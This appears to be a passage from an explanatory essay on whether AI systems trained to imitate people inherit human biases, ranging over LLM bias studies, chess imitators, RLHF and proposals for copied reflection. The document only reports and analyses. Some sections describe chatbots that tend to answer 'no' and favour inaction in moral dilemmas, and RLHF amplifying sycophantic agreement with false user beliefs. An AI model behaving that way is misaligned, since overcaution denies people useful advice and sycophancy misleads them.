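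A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The scores in the table also complicate the title's claim that pretraining plants the biases. Before tuning, when the models were closest to pure imitators, five of the six scores were within 0.04 of zero. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that the biases were already present but hidden, and that tuning brought them out. Alternatively, the untuned models may not have followed the questions well enough for the test to detect anything.

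The swap doesn't show that the biases came from human writing, either. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and pretraining text, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. A better test would train the same network on two collections of text and then tune both copies identically. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but rejected it as too expensive. Their results do show that the tuning data mattered less than the model it was applied to, and that tuning can give one model a human bias and another the opposite bias.

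### Stronger than the human bias

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found biases in chatbots that people have only weakly or not at all. They gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing over acting.

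A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and found another bias. Except for GPT-4o, the models tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Suppose you have caught a colleague stealing. Such a model is likely to answer "no" if you ask whether you should report it, and also if you ask whether you should keep quiet, which is the opposite advice. People didn't do this, so it is a new error.

The omission bias looks like an amplified human bias only in some dilemmas. According to PsyPost, in a set of more lifelike cases the models again showed both biases, while the human participants showed neither. An imitator can't have learned the omission bias from those people's behaviour if they didn't have it.

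According to 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues think the yes-no bias arises in later training, when companies tune models to behave as a good chatbot should. They also think the moral intuitions of the developers and ordinary people involved can be a poor guide. Their explanation is plausible, because advising someone not to do something often sounds like the responsible answer.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Itzhak and colleagues' emphasis on pretraining, because they wanted to explain why models differ from each other. If every developer's tuning makes models more cautious, all the tuned models will tend to answer "no", and swapping one set of tuning data for another will hardly change that. The near-zero scores before tuning fit Cheung and colleagues' explanation quite well.

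Models also amplify human biases in some other areas, but not all. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a study in which models making clinical recommendations had many of the same biases as doctors, often more strongly. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of earlier work, models give less weight to future rewards than people do and are more easily influenced by how options are presented. But their choices between gambles are more consistent than people's, and how much they dislike losses varies from model to model.

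Some models don't choose like people or like rational agents. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped how Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct ranked gambles with three possible outcomes. The rankings fit neither expected utility theory, the usual standard of rational choice, nor prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk.

### What would count against transmission

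A system with a human bias may not have learned it by imitation. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) pretrained a language model on arithmetic, then used its internal representations to predict how people choose between gambles, and between rewards now and rewards later. The predictions were better than those of many existing behavioural models. One explanation is that people depart from rational choice largely because they miscalculate, and a machine might make the same errors when it multiplies probabilities by payoffs. If so, a language model could have a human-like attitude to risk without copying it from people.

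Two systems can show the same measured loss aversion for different reasons, and they may then act differently in the next situation. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares the risky choices of reasoning models and conversational ones, fits prospect theory to their behaviour but treats the result as a summary of the choices rather than the mechanism that produces them.

The best test of whether imitation transmits a bias would be to change the bias in the training data and keep everything else the same. A researcher could train two identical networks, one on the saver's accounts and the other on those of someone who ignores adverts. If both networks then spent equally often after an advert, imitation would have failed to transmit the bias. That would be surprising with plenty of data and familiar adverts, because the training loss penalises any systematic difference from the person. It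 would be much less surprising with a new kind of advert, or after months in which each network relied only on its own past choices.

Binz and colleagues compared Llama before and after training it on human choices. The training brought its predictions closer to people's choices in every one of their experiments. But Namazova and colleagues found that the same training made its switching between slot machines less like people's when it played by itself. So the evidence that imitators reproduce human biases is strong when they predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones, but weak when they act by themselves over a long period, as an assistant managing someone's money would have to.

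## Can an imitator do better than the people it copies without a theory of their mistakes?

An imitator that faithfully copies people's biases can do no better than those people. This is a serious limit because much of the promise of AI lies in making better decisions than human experts. Paul Christiano explains the problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited power. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because nobody has to collect data or limit the computing they use. He nevertheless considered it wide open, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the table isn't enough to solve it without further assumptions.

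### Why accuracy isn't enough

Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but Christiano says that even a perfectly accurate model takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". This is because accuracy cannot distinguish what people value from the mistakes they make. Suppose a driver always brakes half a second late. In one model, the driver wants to brake earlier but reacts slowly, while in another, the driver likes braking late and times it perfectly. Both models predict every stop exactly, so testing their predictions cannot show which is right. Yet a car built to act on the driver's values would brake earlier under the first model and late under the second, as an imitator would.

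Christiano argues that a value learner can improve on human behaviour only through its error model, which specifies what to discard from that behaviour and so what to keep. Most error models are very simple and treat mistakes as random variation around good choices. He thinks such models are good enough for driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that a full account of how people depart from rationality would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

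Some systems trained only on human behaviour already outperform the people who produced it, but their advantage comes from assumptions about mistakes. These assumptions are easy to overlook, so his argument may seem too strong.

### Taking a vote

Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but it makes an error almost certain when each person is more likely than not to make it.

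An imitator can do something similar without holding a vote. Many systems have a setting called temperature, written τ, which controls how strongly they favour the likeliest action. If people take action a with probability p(a), the imitator takes it with probability

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the imitator copies people's probabilities exactly. As the temperature approaches zero, its chance of doing whatever people do most often approaches 100%. With two possible actions, the imitator's chance of taking the right one is as follows.

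| Temperature | If people are right 60% of the time | If people are right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to find out whether this could make an imitator better than everyone it had learned from. They first proved that plain copying can't. At a temperature of 1, an imitator of k equally represented players acts as if it picked one of them at random for every move. Its expected score R is therefore the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's:

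R(imitator) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(player i) ≤ maxᵢ R(player i)

The researchers then trained models to predict the text of games from the chess website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, which is low for the site, and raised the limit to 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

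At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The 1500 model didn't outperform the players in its training data. At a temperature of 1, none of the models did better than the players they were trained on, as expected from the proof.

Weak players often play sensibly until they make one terrible move. If different players make different mistakes, the most common move in each position is usually decent. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that using a low temperature instead of the normal one raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

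They suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes them. They found that moves varied less in the 1500 data, but they could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The explanation is therefore plausible but not established. If it is right, players at that level tend to overlook the same good moves, so a vote among them can't produce those moves.

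A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested the same idea with invented facts. Each simulated expert knew as little as 20 per cent of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature, but at a temperature of 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right answer was usually the most common one even though most experts didn't know it.

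Abreu and colleagues accept that real people often share misconceptions, so voting can fail. They describe two other ways for an imitator to outdo its sources. If lawyers write more about law than other people do, an imitator will answer legal questions mostly as lawyers would. It can also combine facts when no single person knows all of them. Both help explain how a chatbot can know more than anyone who wrote its training data. But neither helps with present bias, which affects lawyers as much as everyone else.

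Turning down the temperature still depends on a theory of mistakes, because it assumes that mistakes are less common than good choices. That is often true of weak chess players, but suppose the saver gives in to 70 per cent of adverts. An imitator at a temperature near zero would give in to all of them. If the adverts mislead the saver, the imitator's help would leave the saver worse off.

Voting also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Chess players all want to win, and Zhang and colleagues score every player with the same reward function. Suppose 60 of 101 people enjoy buying advertised goods and 41 would rather save. At low temperature, an imitator of the whole group would spend on everyone's behalf, as if the 41 were making a mistake.

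### Copying the blunders

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used games from the same website to build Maia, an imitator meant to make human mistakes. Maia predicts what a player of a given strength will do, which is useful for teaching and for providing realistic opponents. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players within a narrow range of ratings.

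Each version of Maia was most accurate for players close to the level it had learned from, and correctly predicted 51 to 53 per cent of their moves. Versions of Stockfish predicted 33 to 41 per cent, and the best version of Leela, a program that learns by playing against itself, predicted 46 per cent. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious errors. Its successor, *Maia-2* (2024), gave higher probabilities than Maia to the moves people had played, and the improvement was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which correctly predicts 57.1 per cent of moves.

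These programs learned from games with the most hurried moves removed. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, put those moves back and trained two almost identical imitators, only one of which was given clock information. When players had less than 5 per cent of their time left, they blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves. In the same positions, the imitator with clock information blundered 11.4 per cent of the time and the other 9.5 per cent. So the more faithful imitator played worse under time pressure, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, also found that clock information improved predictions for players at every level tested.

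In a further test, Dziwniel and Lu gave their imitator the same positions but with a false clock reading that showed plenty of time. Its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent, well below that of the people who had played those positions. An imitator can therefore outperform people by predicting what they would do in better conditions. Someone still has to decide which conditions are better, and in chess a strong program can check the answer. Some proposals for correcting an imitator rely on a similar idea, with careful reflection in place of extra time.

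### Bringing in an outside standard

Each version of Maia learned from twelve million games. That many games are enough to take Leela from random moves to a rating of 3000, far beyond any human. Leela gets much more out of the same number of games because it learns from who wins, whereas Maia learns from what people do. The rules of chess define winning, so Leela needs no theory of human mistakes.

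Developers can use a standard like this to improve an imitator. They could train it only on the moves of players who went on to win. Maia's latest version takes a player's rating as an input, so they could also ask it to play like someone with a high rating, since ratings come from results. Or they could have the imitator make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being good, 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one good one. Reinforcement learning changes the imitator itself so that good attempts become more common.

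All of these methods need some way to recognise a good result. Zhang and colleagues note that offline reinforcement learning, which tries to improve on recorded behaviour, assumes that the record includes rewards. For a computer program or a mathematical proof, an automatic check can supply the rewards. This is a very useful exception to the claim that improvement requires a model of people's errors, and it works because someone can specify what counts as success without inferring it from behaviour.

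Nobody has an automatic check for how well the saver's year went. The system will learn to save if a developer judges months by the bank balance, but to buy if the developer judges them by how much the saver enjoyed their purchases. To choose between these standards, the developer has to decide whether the adverts mislead the saver, which they would also have had to decide to build an error model.

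### Learning the standard from human ratings

Most answers from a chatbot can't be checked automatically either, so developers rely on human raters who compare pairs of answers. A program called a reward model learns from these comparisons to give higher scores to the answers raters prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It can produce better answers than the raters could write, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written.

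The usual formula for the raters' choices is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score, and β measures how reliably raters choose the better answer. This is Xing's model of comparisons without the term for habits unrelated to quality. It is an error model in which raters make random mistakes, mostly when the answers are close in quality. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from good judgement as noise. The model can't represent systematic errors, so they end up in the scores.

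Suppose a user says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. One answer agrees and another politely corrects the mistake. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer that agrees, and β is 1, the reward model will score that answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the true one. Hiring more raters would make the estimate of that percentage more precise, but the false answer would still score higher.

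*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when everyone's ratings are pooled, careful raters may not cancel out a systematic bias in another group, such as distressed raters. In its illustrative example, four-fifths of raters have no preference and one-fifth always choose the answer that agrees with the user, so 60 per cent of all choices favour agreement.

Training can then make the bias stronger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of chatbots to endorse users' false beliefs. If training maximises the score but penalises the chatbot for changing too much, the best policy is

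π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(λ r(y))

π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, and λ is how hard the training pushes for high scores. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to agree with the user about knuckles or correct them. With the difference of 0.41, it will agree 60 per cent of the time when λ is 1, 88 per cent when λ is 5, and 98 per cent when λ is 10. Training that pushes this hard has much the same effect as turning down the temperature, because the raters' slight preference becomes almost a fixed rule.

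Shapira and colleagues also looked for this effect in real models. They found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this changed the chatbots' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They could predict whether a chatbot would become more or less likely to agree by checking which kind of answer scored higher.

Horter and colleagues try to remove such errors by giving each comparison its own β. Another AI estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and β is then

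β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

The researchers choose θ, the level of suspicion at which a comparison starts to lose influence, and k, which controls how suddenly this happens. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a β of about 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets about 0.98. Early in training, a comparison's influence is proportional to its β, so three biased choices have a combined influence of about 0.05, compared with about 0.98 for one sound choice.

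They tested this on questions with known answers, using simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The resulting chatbot favoured unbiased answers more often than one trained in the usual way, and was no worse at unrelated tasks. So a system can learn better judgement from mostly bad ratings if something else identifies the bad ones.

The AI that judged the ratings couldn't do this without help. For some kinds of bias, it tended to misidentify which answer was biased. Horter and colleagues used 20 examples of each bias, with the right answers marked, to find those kinds and reverse the AI's judgments on them. Marking the right answers is easy for a probability puzzle with a correct solution, but for the saver, someone would have to mark which purchases were mistakes.

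### Learning the mistakes as well

Some researchers have tried to infer people's mistakes from their behaviour instead of specifying them all in advance. The theorem shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this, so each attempt has to make further assumptions.

Owain Evans's work with colleagues is an early example. Their model of Alice, a procrastinator, succeeded because the researchers had included present bias among the possible explanations and assumed a fixed value for how unpleasant the work was. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) also modelled people who act on false beliefs.

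*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) allowed for a wider range of mistakes. Its simulated agents could confuse one goal with another, plan only a few steps ahead, or take an action they hadn't intended. In one puzzle, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses its key on the first door without collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck at the second. As soon as it opened the first door, people watching realised that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would fail. A model that allowed only for random slips gave more weight to a yellow gem, which the agent could still reach. The paper's model matched people's judgements, and across all the puzzles of this type its results had a correlation of 0.87 with theirs.

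Alanqary and colleagues gave their model a short list of possible goals and specified the kinds of mistake in advance. They judged it mainly by how well it matched human observers. Their results are therefore good evidence that a program can reproduce people's assumptions about each other's mistakes, but they don't show whether those assumptions are right.

More ambitiously, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's whole method of making decisions. According to Horter and colleagues, work of this kind often gets better results when it builds in known human biases. The theorem would suggest this, since a method that starts with no assumptions about how people plan needs some other information, such as tasks where what the person wants is already known.

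A learner might get a theory of people's mistakes from a general rule, for example by assuming that people choose well when a decision is easy and make more mistakes as it gets harder. This would explain why someone buys the cheaper of two identical loaves but takes out the more expensive of two mortgages. But it wouldn't help much with Bob the smoker or the saver, because lighting a cigarette and buying a coat are easy decisions.

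Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, work in the opposite direction from Evans. They assume that they know what a driver wants and infer what the driver tends to overlook. Their simulated driver can't attend to everything, so it plans as if only some set C of the objects on the road existed. It chooses C with a probability proportional to

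e^(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is how well a plan based on those objects would work on the real road, |C| is the number of objects to keep in mind, and H(C) is the driver's bias. A driver from a warm place, for instance, might be biased against noticing ice.

In a simple driving game, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover those biases from the drivers' behaviour. This worked well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars, because hitting a parked car carried such a heavy penalty that drivers tended to notice parked cars whatever their bias. The method also worked in a realistic simulator with scenes from real roads, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers.

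They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain the behaviour of a driver who overlooked ice as a liking for ice. The model included bonuses for driving over ice, with sizes chosen to fit the behaviour best, but the match was still poor. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted model crossed one and largely avoided the other. So behaviour can be evidence for a bias over a particular explanation in terms of values. This is consistent with the theorem because the comparison allowed only a few adjustable bonuses, whereas the theorem allows any reward function.

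Banerjee and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on human drivers, and they leave inferring rewards and biases together to future work. A possible next step is to measure a person's biases where the goal is known and assume the same biases operate elsewhere. An experimenter could show the saver adverts during a game, pay them for every coin left at the end, and see whether they still spend. If they do, and if they care only about the payment, the adverts are misleading them in the game. But at home the saver can keep what they buy, and the experiment can't show whether they are glad to have it.

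## Could an imitator correct itself by copying how people reflect?

People often notice their own mistakes. In January, the saver might find three coats in the wardrobe with the labels still on and decide to ignore the next advert. That decision is as much a part of the saver's behaviour as the purchases were, so a faithful copy of the saver should be able to make it too. This is the best reply defenders of imitation have to the objection that it copies people's mistakes and leaves no way to correct them.

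Paul Christiano favours something similar. In a comment under the essay where he stressed the need for an error model, he says he is pessimistic about finding hidden values in human behaviour. He prefers to define value by using the human policy to guide a process of deliberation. The AI would predict what a person would conclude after thinking carefully, and act on it. Another commenter imagined giving people more and more information about the results of their actions and more time to think, and having the AI estimate where this would lead.

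### Asking the copy to think it over

An imitator can predict that the saver will spend when an advert appears. It may also be able to predict what advice the saver would give about running the account in months with adverts, if asked after a quiet weekend reviewing last year's bank statements. To learn this, it would need records of the saver reflecting, such as diaries or conversations about money. It could then follow the predicted advice when the next advert appears.

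Let s be the moment when the advert appears, and let ρ(s) be the situation of calmly reviewing what to do in s. A plain imitator acts according to π(a | s), while a reflective one acts according to π(a | ρ(s)). Both use the same copy of the person, and the designer has only changed the situation in which it decides.

Suppose the saver would conclude that they never wear the coats, wouldn't have thought of buying them without the adverts, and would rather have had the money for a deposit on a flat. The AI would then save, even though nobody had told it that adverts mislead people. A contented shopper might conclude that they enjoyed the coats, and the AI would keep buying. So with this method, the AI can tell apart two people who make the same purchases.

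Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because what people say on reflection is also part of their policy. Someone who enjoys every coat but whose parents taught them that spending is shameful might buy exactly what the misled saver buys and condemn the purchases in the same words. A designer who acts on those words has assumed that calm judgements are a better guide to people's values than purchases are. This is a normative assumption, but it is much easier to state than an error model. The designer doesn't have to list or measure the person's biases, because the person identifies the mistakes by criticising their own behaviour.

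### More time, more copies and an assisted person

A weekend of thought may be enough for the saver's decisions about coats, but not for planning a city. The simplest way to extend the copy's thinking is to run it for longer with more information. If the training data contain only an hour of continuous thought, a designer could pass one copy's notes to a fresh copy every hour. Copies of the saver could then go through ten years of statements and check which purchases were still in use, a job the saver would never finish. But errors can build up. If each handover preserves the line of thought 99 per cent of the time, a hundred handovers will preserve it only about 37 per cent of the time.

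Copies could also consult one another. One might total the purchases, another might work out how soon the saver could afford a deposit, and a third might make the case for the coats. A fourth would read their reports and decide. Christiano's version of this idea is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". It describes a person who answers questions with help from a machine that predicts what the person would answer with that same help. The copies all share the person's biases, so those biases won't cancel out as the random blunders of many chess players do. Consulting helps because the copies can do more work on a question than one person could.

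A third method is to train an imitator on a person who already has an AI assistant, and then repeat the process. If H is the person and A₀ is the first imitator, then

A₀ ≈ H

Aₖ₊₁ ≈ H assisted by Aₖ

The saver would first manage the account alone, and A₀ would learn from that. The saver would then manage it with A₀ preparing summaries and checking old purchases, and A₁ would learn to produce the decisions the two reached together. Christiano argues in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that copying experts who use AI systems can "radically exceed human capabilities", but he calls it a big open question whether the approach can make full use of whatever AI can do. Because the real person takes part in every round, they may notice when the assistance goes wrong.

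Michael Cohen pointed out that if the real person always acts as the manager in this kind of training, the imitator gets no new examples of the smaller jobs, such as making a spreadsheet for a manager to read. He preferred a flexible hierarchy in which copies decide how to divide the work and consult the real person when they expect to learn enough from the answer.

### Extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), that a powerful AI should act on people's idealized judgements, doing what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

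In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. An AI that could examine Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has made up the excuse. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. As with the saver's coats, the decision is rejected because it violates the person's own standards.

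Someone has to define a procedure for getting from Fred's mind to Fred's volition. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a dynamic, and he warns that the name doesn't make a procedure good. A programmer could give the same name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

Copying how a person deliberates seems to require much less theory. Each step is whatever the person would do next, so nobody has to define how a mind changes when it thinks faster. But someone still has to decide what the copy reads, whom it consults, when it stops, and which answer to use if it changes its mind. These choices also define a dynamic, though the human policy supplies most of the steps.

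Yudkowsky proposes three warning signs: "spread", when a person's volition is hard to predict; "muddle", when it contradicts itself; and "distance", when it would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. The saver could easily understand a decision to ignore adverts, so its distance is short. A conclusion that took a thousand copies a century to reach might make no sense to the saver. Yudkowsky would let such distant conclusions prevent an action more readily than start one. If there were too much spread and muddle, he would have the AI stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. A designer could apply similar tests to copied deliberation by running it several times and acting only when the answers agreed.

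### Does reflection correct people's mistakes?

The Allais problem tests how people respond to arguments about their own choices. Suppose you hold one of 100 lottery tickets, each equally likely to be drawn, and have to choose between a safe and a risky set of prizes. You then face a second choice with different prizes.

| Choice | Option | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
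| First | Safe | €30 | €30 | €30 |
| First | Risky | €40 | nothing | €30 |
| Second | Safe | €30 | €30 | nothing |
| Second | Risky | €40 | nothing | nothing |

Some people take the safe option in the first choice, where it guarantees a prize, and the risky option in the second. This violates the sure-thing principle, which is that tickets that pay the same under both options shouldn't affect which one you pick. In each choice, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same under both options, and without them the two choices are identical.

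Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice includes the sure-thing principle, but he broke it himself when Allais gave him a choice between gambles in 1952. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) describe how he then convinced himself that he had made an error. A good copy of Savage would make the same mistake and, given time to reflect, the same correction.

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would change their minds too. They asked 29 people to choose, gave them an argument for choosing the other way, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. Their study was small and the choices were hypothetical, but a later experiment at the University of Osnabrück, with 147 participants and real payments, supported the result.

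In the later experiment, 60 people broke the principle at first and then read an argument for it, and 32 of them switched to following it. The other 87 followed the principle at first and then read Allais's argument for breaking it, and 33 switched to breaking it. Nearly half the participants changed their position, but the number who broke the principle went from 60 to 61, so reflection hadn't brought the group any closer to following it.

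Some of these people may have answered inconsistently, as people often do when offered the same gamble twice. Each person also read only one short argument, and they might have agreed more after studying both. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on a copy's answer after a single round of reflection, since the answer may depend on which argument someone chose to show it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found better evidence that people correct themselves. They first asked participants which principles they wanted their choices to follow, and 83 per cent selected the sure-thing principle. Three-quarters of those people then made choices that broke it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34 per cent of them changed their choices, 16 per cent gave up the principle, and about half did neither.

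A copy may also fail to notice that it has anything to correct. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues developed a test for people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. Only one of their 661 participants said they were more biased than average, according to JBHE's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015). The size of a person's blind spot was unrelated to their intelligence, so a more intelligent copy might still have one.

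Scopelliti said in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that people with a larger blind spot pay less attention to advice and are less likely to learn from training meant to reduce bias. This is a problem for copied reflection because a faithful copy of such a person would also resist advice from other copies. However, *Bias Blind Spot*, a research summary from Bayes Business School, says that knowing they are vulnerable to bias can make people more open to advice.

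One possible remedy for the blind spot is to show the copy its own accounts as if they belonged to a stranger. A saver who defends buying coats might quickly see that adverts were draining someone else's savings. But people can also misjudge strangers, and the copy might wrongly treat an ordinary liking for coats as a bias. The designer has to decide whether to trust the copy's verdict on itself or its verdict on the supposed stranger.

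### Who chooses the conditions of reflection?

The order of the evidence could matter too. If the saver's copy reads how much the coats cost before it reads how much pleasure they gave, it may dismiss the pleasure as an excuse for the expense. If it reads about the pleasure first, the cost may seem reasonable. A perfect copy of anyone subject to this effect would reproduce it.

People also disagree about what makes someone wiser. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, one participant said they would send a person to LessWrong, a website about rational thinking, until they reasoned well enough, and then ask them again. Another replied that someone else would send the person to church. An AI might correctly predict what the person would believe after either experience, but that wouldn't determine which prediction it should act on. Choosing the conditions of reflection therefore requires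 a normative assumption.

One answer is to let the person choose. Yudkowsky wants people's volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so Fred would have a say in which of his desires to include. But the person's choice can again depend on when someone asks. The saver might want to reflect with a fashion magazine just after seeing an advert, and with a book about budgeting just after paying the rent. Asking the saver which mood to trust repeats the problem, because they will be in some mood when they answer.

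The disagreement may not matter much in practice if many sensible conditions for reflection lead to the same answer. The saver might reject the unworn coats after reading either book, after talking to a friend, or after a month without adverts. A designer could act on that conclusion without deciding which kind of reflection is best. People are less likely to all agree, after reflection, about religion or about how much of their own comfort they should give up for strangers.

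### Conditions nobody has experienced

Wei Dai worries that people have "human safety problems", meaning that they aren't safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would have the same problems. These are especially serious for copied deliberation, because it may take place in very unusual conditions. A copy might think for centuries, talk mainly to other versions of itself, or decide what to do with more power than any person has had. People's habits of judgement developed in much more ordinary conditions, where friends disagree with them and they have to stop thinking to sleep.

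Cole Wyeth, whose case for imitation rests on copying the whole person, accepts part of this worry. Discussing copies that would run for a thousand years, he said the right behaviour wasn't even clear, since no human has lived that long. With the saver and the persuasive friend, a designer could fill the gap in the record by watching what happened, but nobody can watch the saver think for a thousand years. Even if someone could predict the result, that much thinking might leave a person obsessed or confused, and an accurate copy would end up the same way.

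Running many copies for a day each would keep conditions more familiar. Wyeth thinks this could be powerful but would probably make the system much less capable than the alternatives. This approach also doesn't fully answer Dai, because if each copy starts from the last one's conclusions, a long series of ordinary days can still lead to strange ones.

### Can an imitator go on learning as a person does?

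Someone who reflects for a year also learns new ideas and skills along the way. In 2025, Wyeth and Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, debated whether an imitator could do the same. They were discussing a plan that Wyeth had developed with Abram Demski. A person would take advice from a slightly smarter AI, under rules designed to make harmful advice useless. For example, the adviser might be allowed only to supply mathematical proofs, which a program would check. An imitator would then learn to act as the person and adviser had acted together, and would take the person's place in the next round, with a smarter adviser. Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe. (He later came to doubt that the plan would work, partly because it is hard to limit how much computing has gone into an adviser built from a language model.)

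Byrnes objected that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person but not how the person works things out over weeks and months. He gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. A network could be trained on every stage of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. Byrnes was sure that this network, with its weights fixed, couldn't continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human, just by predicting what would come next. He thought human learning posed the same difficulty. If so, each round of copying in Wyeth's plan would lose the person's ability to learn.

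Developers could add another learning process to the imitator, but Byrnes pointed out that the safety argument would then no longer apply. He imagined an AI that learns to play Pac-Man by copying people who are always kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by trying to increase its score, it will soon stop being kind. Similarly, a copy of the saver that kept learning by trying to increase its bank balance might end up never spending anything, whatever the saver would have concluded.

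Wyeth replied that he wanted a system trained only by imitation, using better methods that could copy people over longer periods. Since people learn, a sufficiently faithful copy would learn as they do. He also thought that a future imitator could match AlphaZero's progress if it could play about as many games, even with a different method.

Byrnes developed his objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026). Learning changes the connections in a person's brain, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model can only use its existing weights to process the text in front of it. He suggests training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it a textbook on the subject. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model wouldn't be able to build on what it read. A human student could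 do so after months of study, because each new idea would become part of how the student thinks.

One commenter answered that a model could write explanations for itself and use them in later reasoning. Byrnes replied that the model would read its own notes "with fresh eyes" at every step, so the notes would be no easier to understand than the textbook. The commenter thought training could teach a model to write notes it could easily use, though perhaps very inefficiently. They disagree about what current networks can do, and an experiment like the one Byrnes describes could do a lot to settle it.

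In a later discussion, Wyeth suggested that the imitator could change its weights as it ran, using a learning method it had picked up by imitation. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if designers already had a family of learning methods that included the human one. Training would then only have to find the one that matched the person. But he asked why anyone would then need Wyeth's elaborate plan, since they could simply run a million copies of a person at 100 times normal speed. Wyeth answered that copies might not stay faithful over such long periods, and that people would eventually want something more capable than a fast human.

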